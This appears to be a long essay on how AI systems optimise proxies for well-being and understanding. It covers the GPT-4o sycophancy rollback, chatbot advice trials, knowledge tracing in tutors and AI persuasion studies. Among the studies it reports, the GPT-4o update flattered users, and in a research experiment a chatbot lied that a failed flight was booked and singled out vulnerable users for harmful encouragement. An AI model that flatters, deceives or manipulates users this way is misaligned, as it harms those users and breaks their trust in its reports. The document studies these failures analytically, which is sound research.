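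*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, looked for early signs that an occasional user was about to become a regular one, as about 4 per cent did. Saving images and exploring topics in depth remained positive signs when the engineers measured clicks per image and compared them with the user's own habits. Clicking a lot and browsing lightly across many topics, which had also looked like positive signs, became negative ones. Raw click counts had been misleading because people who see more images also click more. The engineers now reward recommendations that lead to saving and in-depth exploration, and penalise those that people open and abandon within a second.

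Ordinary data can supply this missing knowledge, but it covers only who comes back. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a return visit is better evidence than a long session because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Even in that model, a return visit shows only that the net value to the user is above zero. Someone who gains 1 from each visit returns just as reliably as someone who gains 10. People who open an app out of habit may return without gaining anything.

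### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot users can approve or disapprove of individual replies. In April 2025, OpenAI began using this feedback in a new way to train GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account.

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (unjustified flattery or agreement). The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

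The honest and flattering replies from earlier show how a change of weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal tracks well-being, so it gives the honest reply 2 and the flattering reply −1, while the thumbs signal gives them 2 and 5. If the primary signal has three times the weight of the thumbs signal, the honest reply scores 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 and the flattering reply scores 3 × (−1) + 5 = 2, so the honest reply wins. If the thumbs signal has twice the weight of the primary signal, the flattering reply wins, with −1 + 2 × 5 = 9 against 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. Changing the weights doesn't reduce the accuracy of either signal or the system's knowledge of people.

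Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive results. The trial with users measured thumbs, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward and couldn't reveal errors that the two shared. The expert testers' unease was more useful because it was based on different evidence.

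The update finished rolling out on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It called its 2 May explanation an early assessment, so the relative importance of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal is uncertain.

Training went wrong mainly because of the reward. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, so nobody needed new psychology to know that it was unwanted. But OpenAI lacked knowledge it needed when it decided to release the model, because nobody had measured how much the model flattered users. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

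### Flattery aimed at the people who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of this failure in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved when it supported them. The model at first gave almost entirely safe answers, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage these users.

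In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. They tended to disapprove when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that it had booked the flight or to talk them out of the trip. Training on user approval rewarded the chatbot for lying because users did not know the booking had failed.

The researchers also tried a more realistic mixture in the therapy setting, in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Short descriptions of the users hinted at which ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to pick out these users and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. If this lowers well-being by 10 points for each of those users and leaves the others unaffected, average well-being falls by only 0.2 points, which a company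 that watches averages could easily miss.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that better knowledge of people can make a system with the wrong reward more harmful. The model had to learn which users were vulnerable before it could treat them differently. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results can't show how many real people would do the same.

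Flattery can also affect people who never use the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that flattering models reduced people's intentions to act considerately towards others and made them more dependent on the model. If Ana quarrels with her brother and a chatbot tells her she was right, she may approve of the reply and leave the quarrel unresolved. Her brother can't rate the reply, and even a perfect measure of Ana's feelings would not include his, so a developer who cares about both of them needs a different goal as well as better data.

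Some effects may appear only with repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had access to the earlier conversations, some had a summary of the person's survey answers, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had information about them. Developers who test a chatbot only in single conversations would miss these changes.

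### Advice that people follow

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether a chatbot's advice benefits people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The version they used, from May 2024, predates the flattering update. About 95 per cent of them returned two to three weeks later to answer questions again.

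The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine conditions. In eight of them, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight covered every combination of whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether it gave specific steps or general advice, and whether it had personal information about the user. In the ninth, the control condition, people talked about their hobbies and also received suggestions from the chatbot that they could follow.

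At the second session, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and neither of the other choices had a clear effect. Even among people who reported the most severe problems, 62 per cent followed the advice. They were also about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

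To measure well-being, the researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and job satisfaction into one score. Relative to their starting scores, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower immediately after the conversation than people who had discussed hobbies. By the second session they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the advice had no detectable lasting effect compared with talking about hobbies. People whose chatbot had personal information did slightly better than those whose chatbot had none, but no better than the control group.

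People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it. But this was just as true of advice about hobbies, so it is weak evidence that the content of the advice helped. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better. Rates of worsening depression and anxiety were similar in all nine conditions, at roughly 6 to 8 per cent.

A single 20-minute conversation was unlikely to transform most people's lives, and the trial does not show what happens to someone who consults a chatbot every day. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial only compares personal advice with casual chat. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have exaggerated. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, though these made up only 0.09 per cent of the total.

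The trial still shows that people can follow a chatbot's advice without benefiting from it. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for getting people to take its advice would have counted these conversations as a success. The trial can't show why the benefit was missing. GPT-4o's training may have favoured advice that sounds good, in which case a different reward might help. Luettgau and colleagues found one hint of this in an exploratory analysis, where people were more likely to follow the advice if the chatbot had flattered them more. Another possibility is that nobody knows what a stranger could say in 20 minutes to improve someone's life. A chatbot with the right goal would then first have to find out, perhaps through trials like those economists run on cash payments.

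### Training for long-term well-being

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should change the reward used to train chatbots. Developers usually ask people which of two replies they prefer, then train the chatbot to make replies like the preferred one more likely. This works well for computer code or summaries, which people can judge immediately, but badly for someone who asks every few days whether a person who rarely answers his messages is interested in him. He will be pleased each time the chatbot says the other person is probably busy, but after two months he may wish he had seen the truth sooner.

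Under the proposal, every developer would offer at least one widely available, optional mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. Developers would judge the mode by outcomes such as less regret, progress towards the user's goals and better relationships, using follow-up questions and established scales days or weeks later.

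The main technical difficulty is that these outcomes arrive late, whereas a thumbs-up arrives in seconds. If a man exchanges 200 messages with a chatbot in a month and his life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7, the developer has only that change by which to judge 200 replies, and a new job may have caused it. Comparing many users helps, but it is slow. If one style of reply raised well-being a month later by 0.05 standard deviations more than another, a developer would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

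Anderson and colleagues describe three substitutes. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's side or offering sympathy without endorsing everything the user says. A harder one is to train a second model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out, and to reward replies that improve the predicted outcome. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by their eventual results, which requires waiting for those results.

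The two cheaper substitutes are new proxies, and a chatbot could learn to raise them without helping anyone. There is a partial defence for the model that predicts outcomes, called potential-based shaping. After each reply, the developer pays the chatbot the change in the prediction V. When the person's actual outcome R arrives, the developer pays the difference between R and the last prediction. Over n replies, the payments add up to

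(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (R − Vₙ) = R − V₀.

The predictions in between cancel out, much like the bonus and the charge at Ana's café. If a flattering reply raises the prediction from 5 to 9, the chatbot gains 4, but it loses that 4 if the user later reports a 5. The chatbot therefore gets quick feedback without any lasting reward for inflating the prediction.

The defence works only if the developer receives R. If the user never answers the follow-up and the developer skips the final reward, the chatbot keeps its 4 points. People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot helps 50 people, who all report an 8, and harms 50 others, who would report a 4, but only 10 of those it harmed reply. The average answer is 7.3, while the true average is 6. Following up with more people would reduce this bias but require more private information, so Anderson and colleagues ask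 developers to collect little and only from volunteers. R is also still an answer to a question, and a chatbot could raise it by making people easier to satisfy, as in the error that Hibbard retracted.

Some critics would change only the product and not the training, for example by adding a setting that makes the chatbot challenge users more. This would be quicker than retraining and easier to reverse. Anderson and colleagues reply that the model's training for approval would keep counteracting such a setting. The GPT-4o update partly supports their reply, since OpenAI reduced the flattery with new instructions but still restored the earlier model.

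Another objection to the proposal is that it is paternalistic, because a company that trains for well-being has to decide what is good for people and may then press it on them. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the mode themselves and be able to leave it. When the chatbot disagrees with a user, it should explain why by citing the evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user should be able to overrule it. The researchers concede that default settings and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to check these too.

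Free choice answers the objection as long as each person's choices are consistent. Suppose Ana turns on the coach in January because she wants to stop avoiding difficult conversations. One night in March, upset after a fight with her brother, she tells it to stop challenging her and take her side. If the coach complies, it fails when she most needs it. If it refuses, it puts what she wanted in January above what she wants now. Kleinberg and colleagues would probably side with her reflective self, but that may not be the Ana of January, because the Ana of March knows what two months of being challenged feels like. Even if a developer with perfect records could predict how satisfied she would be next year under either policy, it would still have to decide whether that prediction justifies letting the chatbot refuse her.

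## Tutoring systems that aim at understanding

An agent whose target is understanding can check its work more directly than one whose target is happiness. A tutoring system can test within minutes whether a pupil can solve a new problem, and the right answer doesn't depend on how she feels about the subject. A developer who trains a chatbot for well-being may wait weeks to find out whether it helped anyone.

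A right answer is still only a proxy for understanding. Suppose Leo has learned to divide by a fraction by inverting it and multiplying. He always gets 6 ÷ ½ = 12 right, but when his teacher asks how many half-litre glasses a 6-litre jug will fill, he halves the 6 and says 3. A pupil who understood division would see that the answer to both is the number of halves in 6. Leo may well think he understands, because he gets full marks on his worksheets. A tutor that maximised his marks on familiar worksheets could succeed by drilling him in the rule, and one that maximised his feeling of understanding could succeed by praising him. A tutor would need to set a problem like the jug one to find out that he doesn't understand division.

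### Estimating whether a pupil knows a skill

Many tutoring systems estimate what a pupil knows by Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It treats each skill separately and assumes that a pupil either knows it or doesn't, which is cruder than most ideas of understanding. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, describe the standard version, which needs four probabilities:

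| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| k | The pupil already knows the skill | 0.4 |
| g | She answers correctly without knowing it (a guess) | 0.2 |
| s | She answers wrongly although she knows it (a slip) | 0.1 |
| t | She learns the skill from one practice problem | 0.1 |

After a right answer, the tutor applies Bayes' rule:

P(known | right) = k(1 − s) / [k(1 − s) + (1 − k)g].

With the example values, the chance that she knows the skill and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that she doesn't know it and guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A correct answer therefore raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. The tutor then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25 for the chance that she has just learned the skill from the problem, which brings the estimate to 0.775. A wrong answer would have lowered it to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08, and the learning step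 would have raised it to about 0.17.

Tutors typically count a skill as mastered when the estimate passes 0.95. Two more right answers would raise this pupil's estimate to 0.945 and then 0.989, so the tutor would move her on after three right answers in a row. Some versions add a fifth probability, that the pupil forgets the skill between problems.

The method gives sensible results only if its four probabilities have sensible values. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, prove that a right answer cannot raise the Bayes estimate if g + s is greater than 1, because pupils who know the skill would then do worse than pupils who don't. They also show that when k is below (1 − g)t / (1 − s − g), which is about 0.114 in the example, a wrong answer raises the estimate, because the learning step adds more than the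 mistake takes away. A pupil at 0.05 would go up to 0.106 after a wrong answer, and her estimate would stay at about 0.11 however many more problems she failed. Shchepakin and colleagues avoid this by requiring the starting estimate to be above the limit.

### Three sets of parameters with one learning curve

Engineers have to estimate the four probabilities from records of pupils' answers. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that the records cannot settle them. They gave three invented sets of parameters, each with a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05:

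| Parameters | Known at the start | Guess rate | Right answers on the 10th problem | Known by the 10th problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Knowledge" | 0.56 | 0 | 79% | 83% |
| "Guess" | 0.36 | 0.30 | 79% | 75% |
| "Reading Tutor" | 0.01 | 0.53 | 79% | 62% |

The sets predict nearly the same share of right answers at every stage of practice. The share on the nth problem is

(1 − s) − (1 − s − g)(1 − k)(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹,

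where k is the chance of knowing the skill at the start. All three sets make this approximately 0.95 − 0.42 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The curve has a ceiling, a gap below the ceiling at the start, and a rate at which the gap closes. These are three numbers, so they can't fix four parameters, which is how *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* explains the result. A class that knows little and guesses well produces the same curve as a class that knows more and never guesses.

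A typical pupil needs eight more practice problems to reach mastery under the "Reading Tutor" parameters than under the "Knowledge" parameters. A tutor that used the wrong parameters would bore some pupils or stop teaching others too early.

Beck and Chang then fitted the model to data from 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who had read aloud to a computer that scored them by speech recognition. They treated each of 3,532 words as a separate skill. An ordinary fit implied that children would need 22,313 encounters with the word "twist" to master it. When they began with rough beliefs about typical learning, guess and slip rates, the figure fell to 15. The two versions predicted answers almost equally well, so their predictions alone gave little reason to reject the one with the absurd estimate. The chance that a version gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a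 randomly chosen wrong one was 0.620 with the beliefs and 0.614 without them.

### What individual sequences add

Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that the model is identifiable after all under mild conditions on its parameters, meaning that enough answers would determine them. They relied on an existing theorem about hidden Markov models, which include knowledge tracing.

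A small calculation with Beck and Chang's own numbers shows how this is possible. Under each set, about 53 per cent of pupils get the first problem right. The sets differ in what they predict for the same pupils on the second problem:

| Parameters | Right again after a right answer | Right after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Knowledge" | 95% | 15% |
| "Guess" | 74% | 39% |
| "Reading Tutor" | 58% | 57% |

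If nobody guesses, a right answer proves that the pupil knows the skill, and she will probably be right again. If nearly everyone is guessing, her first answer barely helps predict her second. Out of 1,000 pupils, about 505 would get both problems right under the "Knowledge" parameters and about 309 under the "Reading Tutor" ones. A teacher could easily tell these cases apart from a record of each pupil's answers in order, but not from the class average for each problem.

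The mild conditions matter in extreme cases, such as when g equals 1 − s. Pupils who know the skill and pupils who don't then give right answers equally often, and no number of answers will separate them. Versions with forgetting also have a second set of parameters that predicts exactly the same answers. It comes from swapping the labels "known" and "unknown" and swapping learning with forgetting. A guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1 then become a guess rate of 0.9 and a slip rate of 0.8, so pupils who "know" the skill get it wrong four times out of five. Answers alone can't exclude this version, so people exclude it by assuming that knowing a skill helps pupils answer correctly.

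Engineers still have trouble with identifiability in practice. Pradhan and colleagues list it among the method's well-known issues, nine years after the reply, and Shchepakin and colleagues warn that fitting software can return very different parameters that match the data equally well. This is compatible with a theorem about unlimited data, because a school may have only a few short sequences for each skill, and the likelihoods of quite different parameters can then be too close to tell apart. Prior beliefs like those Beck and Chang used are a reasonable remedy, but poorly chosen ones would bias the estimates.

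### Fitting the wrong account of learning

The theorem also assumes that pupils learn in the way the model describes, switching from not knowing a skill to knowing it. Doroudi and Brunskill thought that Beck and Chang had conflated identifiability with another problem, "semantic model degeneracy", in which the best-fitting parameters contradict the meanings people give them. For example, the slip rate may be too high to represent occasional carelessness.

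They showed how much damage this can do in a later paper. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated pupils who improve a little with every problem. The chance that a pupil answers the ith problem correctly was

1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γi)),

where θ is her initial ability and γ is how fast she learns. A fast learner of average ability (θ = −2, γ = 0.1) starts at about 13 per cent, reaches 50 per cent on the 20th problem and needs about 50 problems to reach 95 per cent. A slow learner (γ = 0.05) needs about 99.

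The researchers fitted knowledge tracing to 20 answers from each of 200 such pupils. The model has no state for partial knowledge, so the fit treated pupils who were getting about half their answers right as pupils who knew the skill and slipped, with estimated slip rates between 0.41 and 0.45. When a tutor using these parameters estimated a 95 per cent probability that its pupils had mastered the skill, they were answering only 45 to 60 per cent of problems correctly. A tutor using the gradual model continued until they were answering about 96 per cent correctly.

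Even when the simulated pupils did learn all at once, using one average learning rate for everyone put slow learners at a disadvantage. The tutor moved 5.5 per cent of the slow learners (learning rate 0.05) on before they had learned the skill, compared with 0.3 per cent of the fast ones (learning rate 0.3). These simulations show that this can happen, but not how often it does. Corbett and Anderson had found something similar with real students, the weaker of whom scored lower on the final test even though the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material.

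A large dataset may not reveal such a mistake. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) built a different model, in which knowledge grows with practice and decays at a separate rate for each topic. They fitted it to records from 25,000 learners on the Junyi online platform. The estimated forgetting rates correlated at 0.83 with topic difficulty, which appears to show that people forget hard topics faster.

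They then put each learner's answers in random order, which removes any evidence of forgetting, but in the run they tested the correlation barely changed, from 0.845 to 0.829. A version with one forgetting rate for all topics predicted answers just as well. When they simulated answers on the learners' real timetable and made every topic equally easy to forget, the fit still produced a correlation of 0.72, so the "forgetting rate" mostly reflected how often people got each topic wrong.

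The learners did forget. Accuracy was 75 per cent when they returned to a topic within an hour and 59 per cent when they returned after more than thirty days. But about 97 per cent of the gaps were shorter than an hour, so the few long ones had hardly any influence on the fit. In simulations with planned rests and varied practice, Kostanian and Beklaryan recovered the rates exactly when they could observe knowledge continuously and without error. When they had only simulated right and wrong answers, they recovered the rates only partly, even with a planned timetable.

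The dispute over knowledge tracing is therefore less of a problem for an agent than the theorem about wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any wants fit any behaviour if nothing limits how wants produce behaviour. Knowledge tracing does limit how knowledge produces answers, and teachers can investigate whether those limits are right by changing what they ask. Open questions allow less guessing than multiple choice, and a test after a month's break gives evidence about forgetting. Fancsali, Ritter and colleagues report in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* that reading ability affects how pupils do in mathematics software, so a tutor that ignores it may mistake a reading difficulty for a mathematical one. A teacher can check for this by reading word problems aloud to a pupil who keeps getting them wrong.

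### Feeling that one has learned

Asking pupils whether they understand is quicker than any of this, but less reliable. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared how much students felt they had learned with their test scores. They randomly divided students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups. In one class, the first group listened to a polished lecture while the second worked on problems in small teams, using the same material. The groups swapped methods for a class on another topic. After each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a multiple-choice test.

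Students scored about half a standard deviation higher after working on problems than after hearing a lecture, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student from the active class would score higher than about 69 per cent of those who heard the lecture. The researchers thought that students took the effort of active work as a sign that they were learning badly, whereas a fluent lecture made the subject seem easy.

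An agent that maximised the feeling of understanding would have chosen the lecture. The tests came soon after class and covered two topics at one selective university, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. Its direction still shows that the feeling can be a misleading proxy for understanding. Students also know some things about their own learning that a short test misses, such as which step of a proof they accepted without understanding it. A tutor can use students' reports of these things to choose its next question without making the reports its goal.

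### Practising with an AI tutor

Scores can also mislead when pupils have help. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, or with a GPT-4 tutor that had guardrails.

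| Practised with | Practice score compared with books only | Later exam score compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

These are relative changes. If the pupils with books had averaged 30 out of 100 on both the practice and the exam, the ordinary chatbot would have raised practice scores to about 44 and lowered exam scores to about 25. The pupils who used the chatbot did not think they had learned less.

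The guarded tutor was instructed to give hints instead of the full answer, and teachers had supplied it with the correct solution to each problem, common mistakes, and advice on responding to them. The ordinary chatbot had none of this and often got the problems wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from giving pupils answers and how much from giving them wrong ones. Pupils who copied the chatbot's answers would have had less practice whether or not the answers were right.

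Knowledge tracing would badly overestimate what pupils know from such a practice session. Suppose a chatbot lets pupils who don't know a skill answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, so the guess rate is 0.9. With a slip rate of 0.1, a right answer leaves an estimate of 0.4 unchanged, because 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4. A tutor that still assumed a guess rate of 0.2 would count the skill as mastered after three copied answers. To get useful evidence, the tutor has to account for the help or remove it.

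The guarded tutor more than doubled pupils' scores when they practised with its help, but they did about as well alone as they would have without it. A company that used the practice scores to sell the tutor would be treating a proxy as evidence of learning, though a school might still value a tool that makes practice less frustrating without reducing what pupils learn.

The exams followed shortly after practice, so they are weak evidence of how long the effects last. André Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with ChatGPT or by traditional methods and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT answered 57.5 per cent of the questions correctly, against 68.5 per cent for the others. The ChatGPT group could use it as they liked, so the result is a reason for caution about unrestricted help, but it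 doesn't show that a well-designed tutor would have the same effect.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi that tested transfer to new material among 165 UK secondary school pupils. Some chatted with human tutors. Others received messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, which human tutors checked before sending and mostly left unchanged. Pupils helped by LearnLM then solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone. This measure is much closer to understanding than a practice score, because nobody had guided the pupils through those problems. The trial was small and exploratory, and a person supervised every message, so it doesn't show how the model would perform by itself.

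### Where new problems stop helping

Understanding of school mathematics is an easier objective to pursue than happiness because it is easier to test. Examiners can write as many new problems as they like, agree on the answers, and have pupils repeat the test a year later without help. If pupils could solve every kind of fraction problem anyone could think of, in words, pictures and symbols, it would be hard to say what they had failed to understand. Life satisfaction has no equivalent test, because a woman who has learned to answer 8 on a survey will also answer 8 when the question is reworded, whether or not her life has improved.

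Tests also make it easier for the tutor to learn which explanations work. It doesn't need a full theory of how children come to understand fractions, because it can try two explanations on different pupils and compare how the pupils do on an unfamiliar problem.

The advantage depends on the tutor having no quicker way to prepare students for the test. Suppose it takes 50 lessons to teach division properly and one lesson to teach a trick for a single kind of problem. If the examiners use 20 kinds, a tutor rewarded for scores and speed will teach 20 tricks. If they use 1,000 kinds, teaching division properly takes fewer lessons. But a tutor that could predict which 20 kinds would come up next year would go back to tricks, however many kinds there were to choose from. The examiners would then need to keep the tutor from predicting their problems, even though it might detect patterns in their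 choices that they hadn't noticed themselves.

In many subjects, nobody can mark the answers with the same confidence. For example, a newspaper may want its readers to understand why wages have stopped rising, but economists disagree about the reasons. An agent could test whether readers can explain each side's evidence or predict what each side would say about a new case. If it also marked their conclusions, it would be promoting agreement with whoever wrote the marking scheme.

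As with satisfaction scores, equal increases in test scores may not be equal gains, so a tutor can't decide which pupils to help by counting points. Teachers can at least describe exactly what a pupil who scores 50 can do that a pupil who scores 40 can't, which makes the increases easier to compare.

People may also disagree about whether passing tests is enough to show understanding. If understanding is an ability, someone who can explain division, apply it to new cases and correct her own mistakes understands it. If it must also include a conscious sense of seeing why the answer is right, an agent needs evidence about experience and faces the same uncertainty as an agent that aims to make people feel happy. This makes no difference to most teachers, because a child who can do all those things has almost certainly had the experience. It would matter to an agent that could produce the ability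 by altering brains, because the ability might then come without the experience.

Even if the target is a pupil's ability, someone has to decide what help the pupil may use. Examiners already allow calculators for some purposes and not others. Leo will probably have an AI system available for the rest of his life, and he can use it to work out how many glasses the jug will fill. Testing him without the system measures whether he understands division himself, while testing him with it measures whether he can get the jug problem solved. A tutor could improve either result, but it would teach him differently depending on which result his school chose.

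## How much more a happiness maximiser must know than a paperclip maximiser

Imagine two agents that learn, predict and plan equally well and start with the same money and computing power. One aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and the other aims to make people as happy as possible throughout their lives. Both have to deal with people at first, because people own the mines, run the power stations and write the laws.

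To buy steel cheaply, the paperclip maximiser must predict whether a steelmaker will accept a low offer, what he will say in the negotiation and what might change his mind. The happiness maximiser needs the same skills to buy a hospital. It must also know how patients will feel decades after their treatment, and whether a simulated patient would feel anything.

| Knowledge | Who needs it while people control resources | Who needs it once the agent has its own supplies |
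|---|---|---|
| What people will do | Both | Mainly the happiness maximiser |
| What people will say | Both | Mainly the happiness maximiser |
| What persuades people | Both | Mainly the happiness maximiser |
| What people will feel over decades | Happiness maximiser | Happiness maximiser |
| Which beings feel anything | Happiness maximiser | Happiness maximiser |

In the notation of the aliens' offer, both agents need P(x | π), but only the happiness maximiser needs E[H | x, π], the inference from observable facts to happiness. Feelings matter to the paperclip maximiser only where they affect what people do. If voters might ban factories that harm octopuses, for example, it has to know whether voters believe octopuses suffer, but not whether the voters are right.

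The paperclip maximiser also needs specialised knowledge of how to turn metal into clips. This adds little to what it must learn, because most agents that build things need to know about metals anyway.

### What a capable agent must have learned

A mathematical result supports the view that much of this knowledge comes with general ability. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

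They describe the environment as a set of states. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, which leads to the state s′ with probability P. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the probabilities never change, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that it can see exactly which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a warehouse and then loading a lorry, or a choice between several sequences. The agent must handle goals with up to n subgoals, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then work out P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

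√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a supplier agrees to a discount 30 per cent of the time. The agent can succeed by taking action A and then getting at most k discounts in 100 requests, or by taking action B and then getting more than k. A perfect agent takes B if k is 29 or less and A if k is 30 or more. An observer can infer from this switch that the supplier agrees about 30 per cent of the time, although the agent never stated a probability. An agent that knew nothing about the supplier couldn't choose correctly for every k.

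If δ is 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and at most 0.0075 when n is 10,001. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error could be as large as 0.0047 when n is 101, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about it.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action, since such agents need no world model. That exception doesn't apply here, because both maximisers plan far ahead.

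A paperclip maximiser's plans include many subgoals that involve people, such as getting a contract signed or keeping staff from leaving. The theorem suggests that an agent that reliably achieves such subgoals must have a good model of how people behave in response to its actions. But real people don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions. A worker who dies can't return to an earlier state, and one the agent has cheated may respond differently next time.

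The assumption that the agent sees the whole state matters most for happiness, because feelings are latent variables. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what an agent would have to learn about such variables in a partly observed world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to partly observed worlds, to agents that choose partly at random, and to agents that can achieve fewer goals.

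This makes the theorem more realistic but doesn't ensure that a paperclip maximiser understands feelings. Suppose shop assistants enjoy being cheerful to customers in one possible world and find it exhausting in another, but everything the agent can observe is the same in both. A paperclip maximiser would do equally well whichever world it believed it was in. A happiness maximiser might give the assistants longer shifts in the first world and shorter ones in the second.

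Richens and colleagues suggest that world models learned from simple navigation tasks in an environment with no other agents could support much more sophisticated abilities, including reasoning about other minds. Such a model might make psychology easier to learn, but an agent that had never encountered people would still have to learn what makes them happy.

### Persuasion without a goal about happiness

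Current AI systems give more direct evidence about what general training provides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had been paid to research the issues and could earn bonuses for persuading people.

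Talking to one of the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and talking to a model raised it by a further 4.6 points. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p compared with an unrelated chat, and a model increased it by about 21p.

The models were following instructions to persuade, and they didn't need a final goal of making people happy to do it well. A paperclip maximiser could use the same skill to get planning permission for a factory. The comparison is imperfect because developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which gives the chatbots practice at pleasing people.

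The models' advantage seems to come more from speed and volume than from insight into people. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speeds and message lengths, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

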